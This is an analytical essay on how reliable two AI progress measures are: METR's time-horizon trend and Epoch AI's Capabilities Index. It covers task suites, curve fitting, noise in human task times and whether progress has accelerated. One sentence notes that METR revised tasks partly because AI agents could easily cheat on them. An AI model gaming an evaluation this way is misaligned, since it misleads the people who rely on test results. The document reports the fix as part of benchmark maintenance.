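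Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the four-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model that gets that far will look better than it should, which raises the line without making it much steeper. An outside reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this view. Varying the treatment of human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but could shift individual horizons by a factor of more than two.

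### Version 1.1 and the 16-hour limit

By late 2025 the best models succeeded at most tasks in the suite. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Because the best models failed few tasks, the estimates became imprecise. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

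In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 others. It also revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or agents could cheat on them easily. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which brought the upper limit for Opus 4.5 down from 21 hours to 12. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

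METR also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, the package that Epoch AI uses. It ran three models on the new tasks with both packages, and their time horizons hardly changed. The new tasks affected the trend more than the new software did.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
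| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The match in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Both lines therefore start from the same three points, and points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. Among the models METR did retest, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

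The larger suite soon became too easy as well. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 95% range as 5.3 to 66 hours and says she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the "most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete.

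METR acknowledged the problem on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were "unreliable with our current task suite". Any particular set of tasks can only measure up to a certain length, even though human working time has no upper limit. Posting the notice was good practice for an organisation whose reputation rested largely on the chart. But METR could no longer reliably measure the models that mattered most to forecasters, at a time when they badly wanted to know whether progress was speeding up.

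### The November 2026 update

METR published its next major revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focused on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

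The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months (110 days). That is about half the seven months METR announced in 2025. But it lies between the two estimates in January's version 1.1, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so most of the change had already appeared by then.

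Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February allows a rough check of the two trends. A 3.6-month doubling time predicts about 46 hours seven months later, around when GPT-6 Astra appeared, while a seven-month doubling time predicts 24. Astra's estimated horizon of a 40-hour working week is closer to the faster trend. This check is inconclusive because the two estimates come from different task suites and Opus 4.6's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

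The longer scale also depends more on guesswork. Faisal says most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, and many of them would fail. But if METR's staff tend to overestimate how long people need for the longest tasks, the newest models will get horizons that are too long and the trend will look too steep.

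Kinniment and colleagues also use a scale called MCI. They derive it from their own model and explain the method in an appendix. Like a time horizon, an MCI value therefore reflects METR's modelling choices as well as the test results.

Results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's research, but Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models have shown signs of improvement on the design task, where METR rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

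A likely reason for the difference is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check each answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear. Automatically scored suites contain mainly work that this training improves fastest, so their trend may overstate progress on the rest of AI research.

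The judgment tasks can't yet show a trend of their own. There are few of them, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". They also raise the issue of the double role in an unusual form, because METR's staff were judging whether AI can do their own jobs. The staff are well placed to say whether a test design would help METR, and an outside grader would probably judge that less well, but nobody can rerun their opinion as they could rerun a scoring program.

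### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon describe how long a task takes a person. METR rejects the common reading that an AI agent with a 12-hour time horizon can work unattended for 12 hours. An agent that succeeds at a task is typically several times faster than a person because it writes code more quickly, looks fewer things up and often gets a program right on the first try.

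METR wants long tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts only as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide up the problems and finish in an hour.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its time horizon at the time. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore little help in predicting whether a model will work for someone who uses it on the same kind of job every day.

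The baseliners, whose times provide the human comparison, are also new to the project, much like a freelancer or an employee in their first week. An experienced employee could often do the same work far faster. When METR tested AI agents on repairs to its own software, the agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the regular programmers' times.

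An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's daily work. The suite covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. They also did much worse when people judged the overall quality of their work than when a program scored it.

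OpenAI similarly reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite. Faisal also describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. Naam estimated the 80% horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam had to adjust the OpenAI figure, and employees' requests differ from METR's tasks in many ways, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a gap of that size would matter to anyone using the chart to predict when AI will take over ordinary office work.

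METR also warns that its chart is not a full record of the best models. It has limited staff and gives priority to tests that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI. The FAQ on its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. METR's policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it "can stand behind". This keeps bad measurements off the chart, but it also means METR decides when a surprising result is reliable enough to add to its own trend line.

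## How much the time-horizon trend depends on METR's choices

METR had to choose the tasks, decide how long each takes a person and pick a curve to fit to the results. All of these choices affect the time horizons of individual models, but they affect the doubling time much less. The doubling time changes only if early and late models' horizons change by different proportions. For any two models,

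doubling time = time between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

METR's version 1.1 gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 model of March 2023 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, so the doubling time is 151 days. If both horizons were 2.3 times too long, the doubling time would not change, but if only Opus 4.5's were too long by that factor, the correct doubling time would be 186 days. METR fits its line to more than two models, so its own figures differ, but this pair gives a rough idea of how much an error could change the trend.

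### A new set of tasks

When METR switched to version 1.1 of its suite, horizons fell for the oldest models it retested and rose for the newer ones.

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
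| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The estimated time horizon of the first model in the table fell and that of the last model rose, which shortened the doubling time between them from 172 days to 151. METR's fitted doubling time for models since 2023 fell further, from 165 days to 131, partly because METR retested only some of the models.

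Replacing or adding a minority of the tasks shortened the fitted doubling time by a fifth. The 95% ranges for the two estimates overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days), but those ranges allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks.

METR's new testing software played only a small part in these changes, though it mattered for some models. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The software can't explain the drop in the March 2023 GPT-4's horizon, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with the old software.

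The larger suite also relies more on estimates of human working time. METR had timed people on six of the original 14 tasks of eight hours or more, but on only five of the 31 such tasks in version 1.1. Errors in those estimates can change the slope of the trend because they mainly affect strong models' horizons. A weak model fails a very long task whether its official length is 10 hours or 20. If overestimates made Opus 4.5's horizon 50% too long, the correct doubling time for the pair would be 166 days.

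Any suite of this size has few tasks in some length ranges. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for much of 2025. The suite also has few messy tasks. METR scores each task on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8. Messier tasks would change the trend's slope only if they reduced newer models' performance more, or less, than older models'.

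### A mistake in the curve fitting

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made recent models' 50% horizons up to 20% too high. METR's Alexander Barry explained it in a research note that month. The method is supposed to find the horizon and slope that make a model's results most likely, but the code also penalized steep slopes. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a fit from following noise, but here it made every curve too shallow.

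Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks. Its success rate would fall to 50% at 12 hours with a slope of 1, or at 14 hours with a slope of 0.9. A slope that is too shallow therefore makes strong models' horizons too long, because most of their results come from tasks shorter than their horizon. It makes weak models' horizons too short. If a model succeeds at 20% of four-minute tasks, its horizon is one minute with a slope of 1 and 51 seconds with a slope of 0.9.

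The mistake therefore made the trend slightly too steep. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would lengthen the pair's doubling time from 151 days to 159. The error favoured METR's published expectation of rapid progress, but METR reported it itself.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

METR's curve predicts almost certain success on tasks much shorter than a model's horizon, but models occasionally fail very easy tasks. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model manages 90%, the fitting method penalizes the mismatch heavily and flattens the whole curve to reduce the penalty. The flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

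METR demonstrated this by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, though a measure of ability shouldn't fall when a model does better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. In a January note, METR (2026) had also acknowledged that better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately.

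The March note tries 11 alternatives on Opus 4.6. One gives all models the same slope. Another assumes that a model has at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however easy. Several smooth the observed success rates instead of using the formula. The results vary by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

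To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions for the missing family. The version with a common slope predicted best. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the 12 hours METR had calculated with its standard method. Both values are well inside the published range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR had not overstated its precision, but the 12-hour estimate is at the high end of what reasonable methods give.

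The choice of curve affects Opus 4.6's time horizon most because that model was the strongest tested and the closest to the suite's limit. As a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argued, many different curves still produce an exponential trend.

### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks are likely to be shorter than their official lengths, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. METR has few if any 32-hour tasks, so more of the tasks listed at 16 hours are probably eight-hour tasks with overestimated times than 32-hour tasks with underestimated ones.

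Because the errors in the task lengths can't be removed directly, METR estimated their effect by adding more, a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It created 200 altered copies of the task lengths at each of several noise levels and refitted the curve to each copy. It then extended the relationship between noise and time horizon back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With three alternative curves, the corrected horizons ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the choice of curve mattered much less once METR had allowed for noise.

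The correction is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes lengthened it by 150%. METR roughly estimates a 30% reduction for the strongest models but can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. As a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which shortened recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

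METR excludes failed human attempts, which lowers its horizons. ErnestScribbler found in November 2026 that accounting for those attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, which would roughly cancel METR's 30% reduction for noise for the newest models. The two analyses use overlapping data, so the corrections can't simply be multiplied together, but METR's published horizons may be closer to the truth than the noise correction alone suggests.

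ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people. Such an error moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the official times for those tasks understate how long a typical professional would take. The newest models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

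The table below gives the size of each effect and a worst case for the trend, which assumes that the whole change applies to Opus 4.5 and that GPT-4's time horizon stays at 3.5 minutes.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on a recent model's 50% horizon | Doubling time for the pair (published horizons: 151 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | 131 to 179 days |
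| Penalty on steep slopes (now corrected) | Up to 20% lower | Up to 159 days |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 167 days |
| Noise in human times | About 30% lower (0 to 60%) | About 164 days (151 to 190) |
| Limiting tasks to 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower | 155 to 157 days |

The table leaves out the two errors that ErnestScribbler tested, because they affect old and new models alike. Even if failed human attempts raised one model's horizon by 47% and the other's by 28%, the doubling time would stay between 147 and 156 days.

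Even in the table's worst cases, the effect is modest because the error is spread over nearly three years. Over a few months, the same error can change the apparent pace much more. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. Going from 5 hours to 12 in that time implies a doubling time of two months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes and the earlier figure was right, the doubling time was about four months.

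### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time. The curve rises fairly steadily overall but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

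A model that solves about half of the two-minute tasks will therefore solve nearly half of the 30-minute ones. Its 50% horizon could be almost anywhere in that range, and a small change in its results or in the choice of tasks can change the estimate a lot. The new method substantially changed the horizons of six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% ranges. For the strongest models, the old and new methods nearly agree.

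This probably helps explain why the two GPT-4 models' horizons fell so much in version 1.1, since both were in the flat region. It also weakens the evidence that progress has sped up since 2023. The fitted line for that period starts with GPT-4-era models, whose horizons are the hardest to estimate, and ends with models near the limit of what the suite can measure.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit. It did better than the common-slope version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They don't dispute the exponential growth. Release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons, so the calculation can't have created the trend.

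They also found, oddly, that their estimates of the models' general ability, suitably rescaled, match METR's horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own improved horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast ability is growing, even where the task lengths it shows are wrong. In that case, it is safer to conclude from the chart that ability is rising steadily than that AI can now do tasks of a particular length.

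In 83% of cases, a model passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent. A seventh or eighth attempt at the same task would therefore add little information, much less than a new task would.

When its slope is below 1, the curve alone also cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant as the agent works through a task, though several analysts have used it to infer this. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that all three patterns could produce exactly the same curve, given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks.

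### Horizons on other tasks

If METR's trend reflects AI progress and not just METR's choice of tasks, other tasks should show a similar trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to WeirdML, a separate benchmark of machine-learning tasks. The author couldn't afford to pay people to attempt the tasks, and instead used language models to estimate how long a typical human AI researcher would need to reach various scores.

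| | WeirdML | METR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 minutes | About 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 hours | 12 hours |
| Doubling time | 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8) | 4.3 months (since 2023, version 1.1) |

WeirdML's and METR's time horizons differ by a factor of three to seven, but their doubling times are close. The agreement is encouraging because the tasks are different. It supports the trend less than a second set of measured human times would, since language models estimated the times for WeirdML. If the models overestimated the time needed for high scores more than for low ones, WeirdML's trend would be too steep, and METR's estimates for long tasks may have the same fault.

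Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures but not on the second version of WeirdML, where models can't use external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), so it could easily have missed a change of pace. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

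METR has estimated horizons for other benchmarks, often using only each model's overall score. It tested this shortcut on its own suite and reported in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the results were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. A horizon means little for some subjects, such as video understanding, where Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between how long tasks take people and whether AI succeeds at them.

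*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's curve and an alternative to results on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave similar time horizons. The paper still treats these horizons only as summaries of results on this benchmark, because they depend on which people and puzzles the researchers use.

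### A definition that changes the doubling time

The doubling time is fairly stable if analysts use a fixed success rate, such as 50%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task at which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human baseliners. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The difference comes from comparing two falling curves. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, but their success rate falls more gradually than a model's. If both curves are logistic, with slope β for the model and a smaller slope b for people, and the slopes stay the same, then

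growth of the crossing point = growth of the 50% horizon × β / (β − b)

Both growth rates are in doublings per year. If b is 72% of β, the multiplier is about 3.6, which shortens 6.8 months to 1.9. If b were 80% of β, the multiplier would be 5. The crossing point moves faster when the two slopes are closer, and small errors in either slope then make a large difference.

Comparing models with people is sensible, since employers don't expect perfect reliability from staff either. But METR's baseliners may have abandoned long tasks for reasons that would not apply in a job, which would make people look less reliable than they are. The 1.9-month figure therefore deserves less confidence than METR's. It also shows that the doubling time of AI's time horizon depends on how often the AI is required to succeed.

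### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that AI models' time horizons on software tasks with clear scoring rules have grown exponentially for years, doubling about every seven months or faster. This holds for different curves and for both of METR's task suites, and the WeirdML results also suggest it. If every horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, the date when models reach a given level would shift by about five months at METR's 131-day doubling time.

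There is good evidence that time horizons have grown faster since 2023 than the original seven-month doubling time implies, but the exact pace is less certain. Version 1.1's figures depend heavily on a few models at the ends of the trend line. The 3.6-month figure that Kinniment and colleagues published in November rests mostly on estimates of how long tasks take humans, and the checks on version 1.1 can't show whether those estimates are sound.

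An individual model's estimated horizon is much less reliable than the trend. Cotra put less weight on Opus 4.6's estimated horizon than on its record on long tasks. It had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, including four that it solved reliably. That record doesn't depend on a fitted curve, but it does depend on METR having judged the tasks' lengths correctly.

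The 80% horizons are even less certain. METR's alternative curves mostly raise them, by up to a factor of two, but Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. Moss allows tasks of the same length to differ greatly in difficulty, so the chance of success on a typical task can be quite different from the average chance across all tasks of that length. If all the 80% horizons are ten times too high, the trend reaches any given 80% horizon about a year later.

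Moss also fitted four differently shaped trends to the version 1.1 data. They fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts diverge sharply. The straight line is so far a reasonable summary of the measurements, but a forecaster who extends it makes an extra assumption that METR's data can't test.

Outsiders could run these checks because METR published its data and code. METR also published its own mistake and a list of defensible choices, most of which would have made its newest results less impressive. This openness makes it less likely that a forecaster's expectations will shape its statistical analysis unnoticed. It helps less with the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, because testing a different choice means building a new suite and paying people to attempt it.

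## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

METR extends its trend by writing longer tasks and timing people on them, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends its trend by combining many separate tests. Every test eventually saturates, and it does little to distinguish between models that are too weak for it. Ho and colleagues, whose paper set out the index's method, point out that the first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. A trend over several years therefore needs easy tests for old models, hard tests for new ones, and enough models tested on both to show how much harder the hard tests are.

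### How shared models link the tests

The method gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. The logistic curve joins them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Item response theory normally applies this formula to individual questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to each benchmark's overall score, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. They then search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute.

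Suppose three models have taken two tests, but only model B has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | not taken | 50% |

Let both slopes be 1 and the easy test's difficulty be 0. Model A scores 50% on that test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 0. Model B's odds of success on it are four to one, so B's capability is ln 4, or 1.39. On the hard test B's odds are one to four, so that test's difficulty is 1.39 above B's capability, at 2.77. Model C scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 2.77. The formula now predicts that C would score 94% on the easy test, which it hasn't taken, and that A would score 6% on the hard test, which it hasn't taken either.

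The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B scored 30% on a rerun of the hard test, the test's estimated difficulty would fall to 2.23, and C's estimated capability would fall with it, even though C's score had not changed.

Real tests have different slopes, and estimating them requires many models that have taken several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs, and excluded models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the best models would cross that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and in 11 months on ARC-AGI.

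### Choosing the scale and the inputs

The formula uses only the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so adding ten to all of them would leave the predictions unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would also leave them unchanged. The scale's zero and unit therefore have to be chosen. The paper gave WinoGrande, an old language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The paper had put those two models at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on its scale equals about 24 ECI points.

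In the example, setting A at 130 and B at 150 would put C at 170. If B scored 30% on the hard test in a rerun, C would drop to 162.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On any one test, a ten-point rise in ECI multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor wherever the model starts. That factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. The FAQ also describes ECI values as meaningless by themselves.

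Epoch AI takes the scores for 32 of the index's 59 benchmarks from outside leaderboards. For another 14, all older tests, it uses scores that developers reported. The early part of the trend therefore depends more on developers' own figures than the recent part does. When Epoch AI has several scores for one model on the same test, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, it keeps the highest.

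Epoch AI also adjusts scores before the fit. It subtracts the benefit of random guessing and corrects for known error rates in answer keys. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old FrontierMath Tier 4 becomes about 63%, because Epoch AI counts only 60% of those problems as sound. If a model has taken both the old and corrected versions of a test, Epoch AI uses only the corrected version. It doesn't adjust for errors that nobody has counted, so those errors hold down the best models' scores.

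Developers may also tune their models for well-known tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers publicise with estimates from benchmarks they don't. The publicised benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, or about three ECI points. The difference was not statistically significant, but a gap of that size often separates rival models at the top of the index.

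Google DeepMind paid for the paper, and two of its five authors worked there. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is an independent product to which Epoch AI holds full rights, and its code is public. This gives Google DeepMind much less influence than OpenAI had over FrontierMath, whose problems OpenAI owned. Google DeepMind still has an interest in the results because its Gemini models compete for first place.

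### The change to a Bayesian model

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index scores. The old method found the single best-fitting set of values and estimated their uncertainty by refitting to random resamples of the data. The new Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, then calculates how probable each combination is given the benchmark scores. For each model, Epoch AI publishes the average capability value and the range that contains the middle 90% of the probability.

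The new method keeps the logistic curve but handles errors differently. It allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less scatter near 0% and 100%. At an expected score of 97%, for instance, the assumed scatter is about a third of what it is at 50%. The paper's method gave a two-point miss the same weight at both levels. Scores near a test's ceiling can therefore count for more under the new method, which helps to separate the leading models but makes an undetected error in an answer key more harmful. Epoch AI also now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

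Stewart reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The change also lets Epoch AI compare models directly. It now gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scores about three points lower than Astra. A lead that small can be nearly certain when the two models' scores share most of their uncertainty. If the hardest tests are harder than Epoch AI thinks, its estimates for both models are too low, but their order doesn't change.

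The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no error range because Epoch AI fixes their scores. Every other model's range describes its position relative to the anchors and tends to widen with distance from them. In data from September, before the new method, GPT-5.1's 90% range was about two points wide and Claude Fable 5's was more than six. The best models are now over 20 points above GPT-5, so a small error in the estimated gap between the anchors has a large effect on those models' scores.

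### How GPT-6 Astra went from 166 to 169

Epoch AI's published score for GPT-6 Astra rose within weeks of the model's release. Jaeho Lee reported a score of 166 in September in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by November it was 169.

| Model | 1 September data | Lee's article | 23 October | 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | | 166 | 169 | 169 |
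| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 164 | 166 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161 | 162 | | |

The Bayesian method probably doesn't explain this. Stewart already listed Astra at 169 on 23 October, and Epoch AI announced the new method on 11 November as a change it had just made.

The more likely cause is new test results. Epoch AI refits all the models together whenever it adds data, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it, as model C's did in the example. Other models' scores changed too. Fable 5.1 gained two points, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had gained about one by the time of Lee's article.

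Some of the movement may come from the whole scale stretching. Epoch AI fixes the gap between the two anchors at 20 points, so if new results shrink the estimated gap, every model above GPT-5 moves up in proportion to its distance from GPT-5. Allowing for rounding, a stretch of 12 to 22% would account for both Astra's rise and Fable 5.1's. New benchmark scores for the two models could also account for the rises, and the published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

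Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Some revisions are smaller. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis to 153.1 in the September data, while its error range narrowed from about seven points to four. A newly released model has few benchmark results at first, so each new result can change its index score more.

### The trend since September 2024

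Epoch AI draws its trend through the models that held the record when they came out. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the record has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's data insight. Earlier models, and later ones without reasoning, improved by 6 points a year. The reasoning models started almost five points above the trend for the other models, or about nine months of progress at the older pace.

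Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it was released on 9 November 2026. The trend fitted in September had predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, and would not have reached 174 until April 2027. Epoch AI noted that Fable 5.2 was above the trend but called its score "just one data point".

The trend used the scores as they stood on 1 September, but Fable 5.2's score came after the autumn revisions, so the two may not be directly comparable. If those revisions did stretch the scale by 12 to 22%, Fable 5.2 would have scored only 170 or 171 on the September scale. It would then be two to four points above the trend line instead of six, and well inside the predicted range. Recalculating the trend with November's scores would show how far above the line it is.

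### Did progress speed up?

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at whichever date best fit the data. They found that the pace had nearly doubled in spring 2024, by a ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that they had set for detecting an acceleration. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

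Epoch AI later extended the data back to December 2021 and again found that the pace had nearly doubled in April 2024, but warned that scores from before 2023 were very uncertain. In April 2026 it used a more demanding test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity, and measured how well each one predicted the following six months. It then added one more model and repeated the process. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test supports a speed-up but does not establish its shape.

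The apparent size of the speed-up depends heavily on GPT-4. The 6-point figure comes from ten non-reasoning models, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023. No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, and Claude 3 Opus then did so by only 0.3 points. Refitting the line without GPT-4, using the other nine published scores, raises the earlier pace from 6.4 points a year to 10.8. Leaving out the first reasoning model changes the later pace only from 14.2 to 13.9.

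| Analysis | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, converted to ECI points | 8 | 16 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data from December 2021 | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| The same without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |

A trend line that includes GPT-4 averages a year of standstill with a year of fast progress, though there is no good reason to exclude the model. Non-reasoning models were already improving quickly from early 2024. This fits the spring date that Ho and colleagues found for the change of pace, several months before the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning probably explains the jump that autumn better than the whole change of pace. Epoch AI warns that developers changed several things at about that time, including how much computation models use to answer a question.

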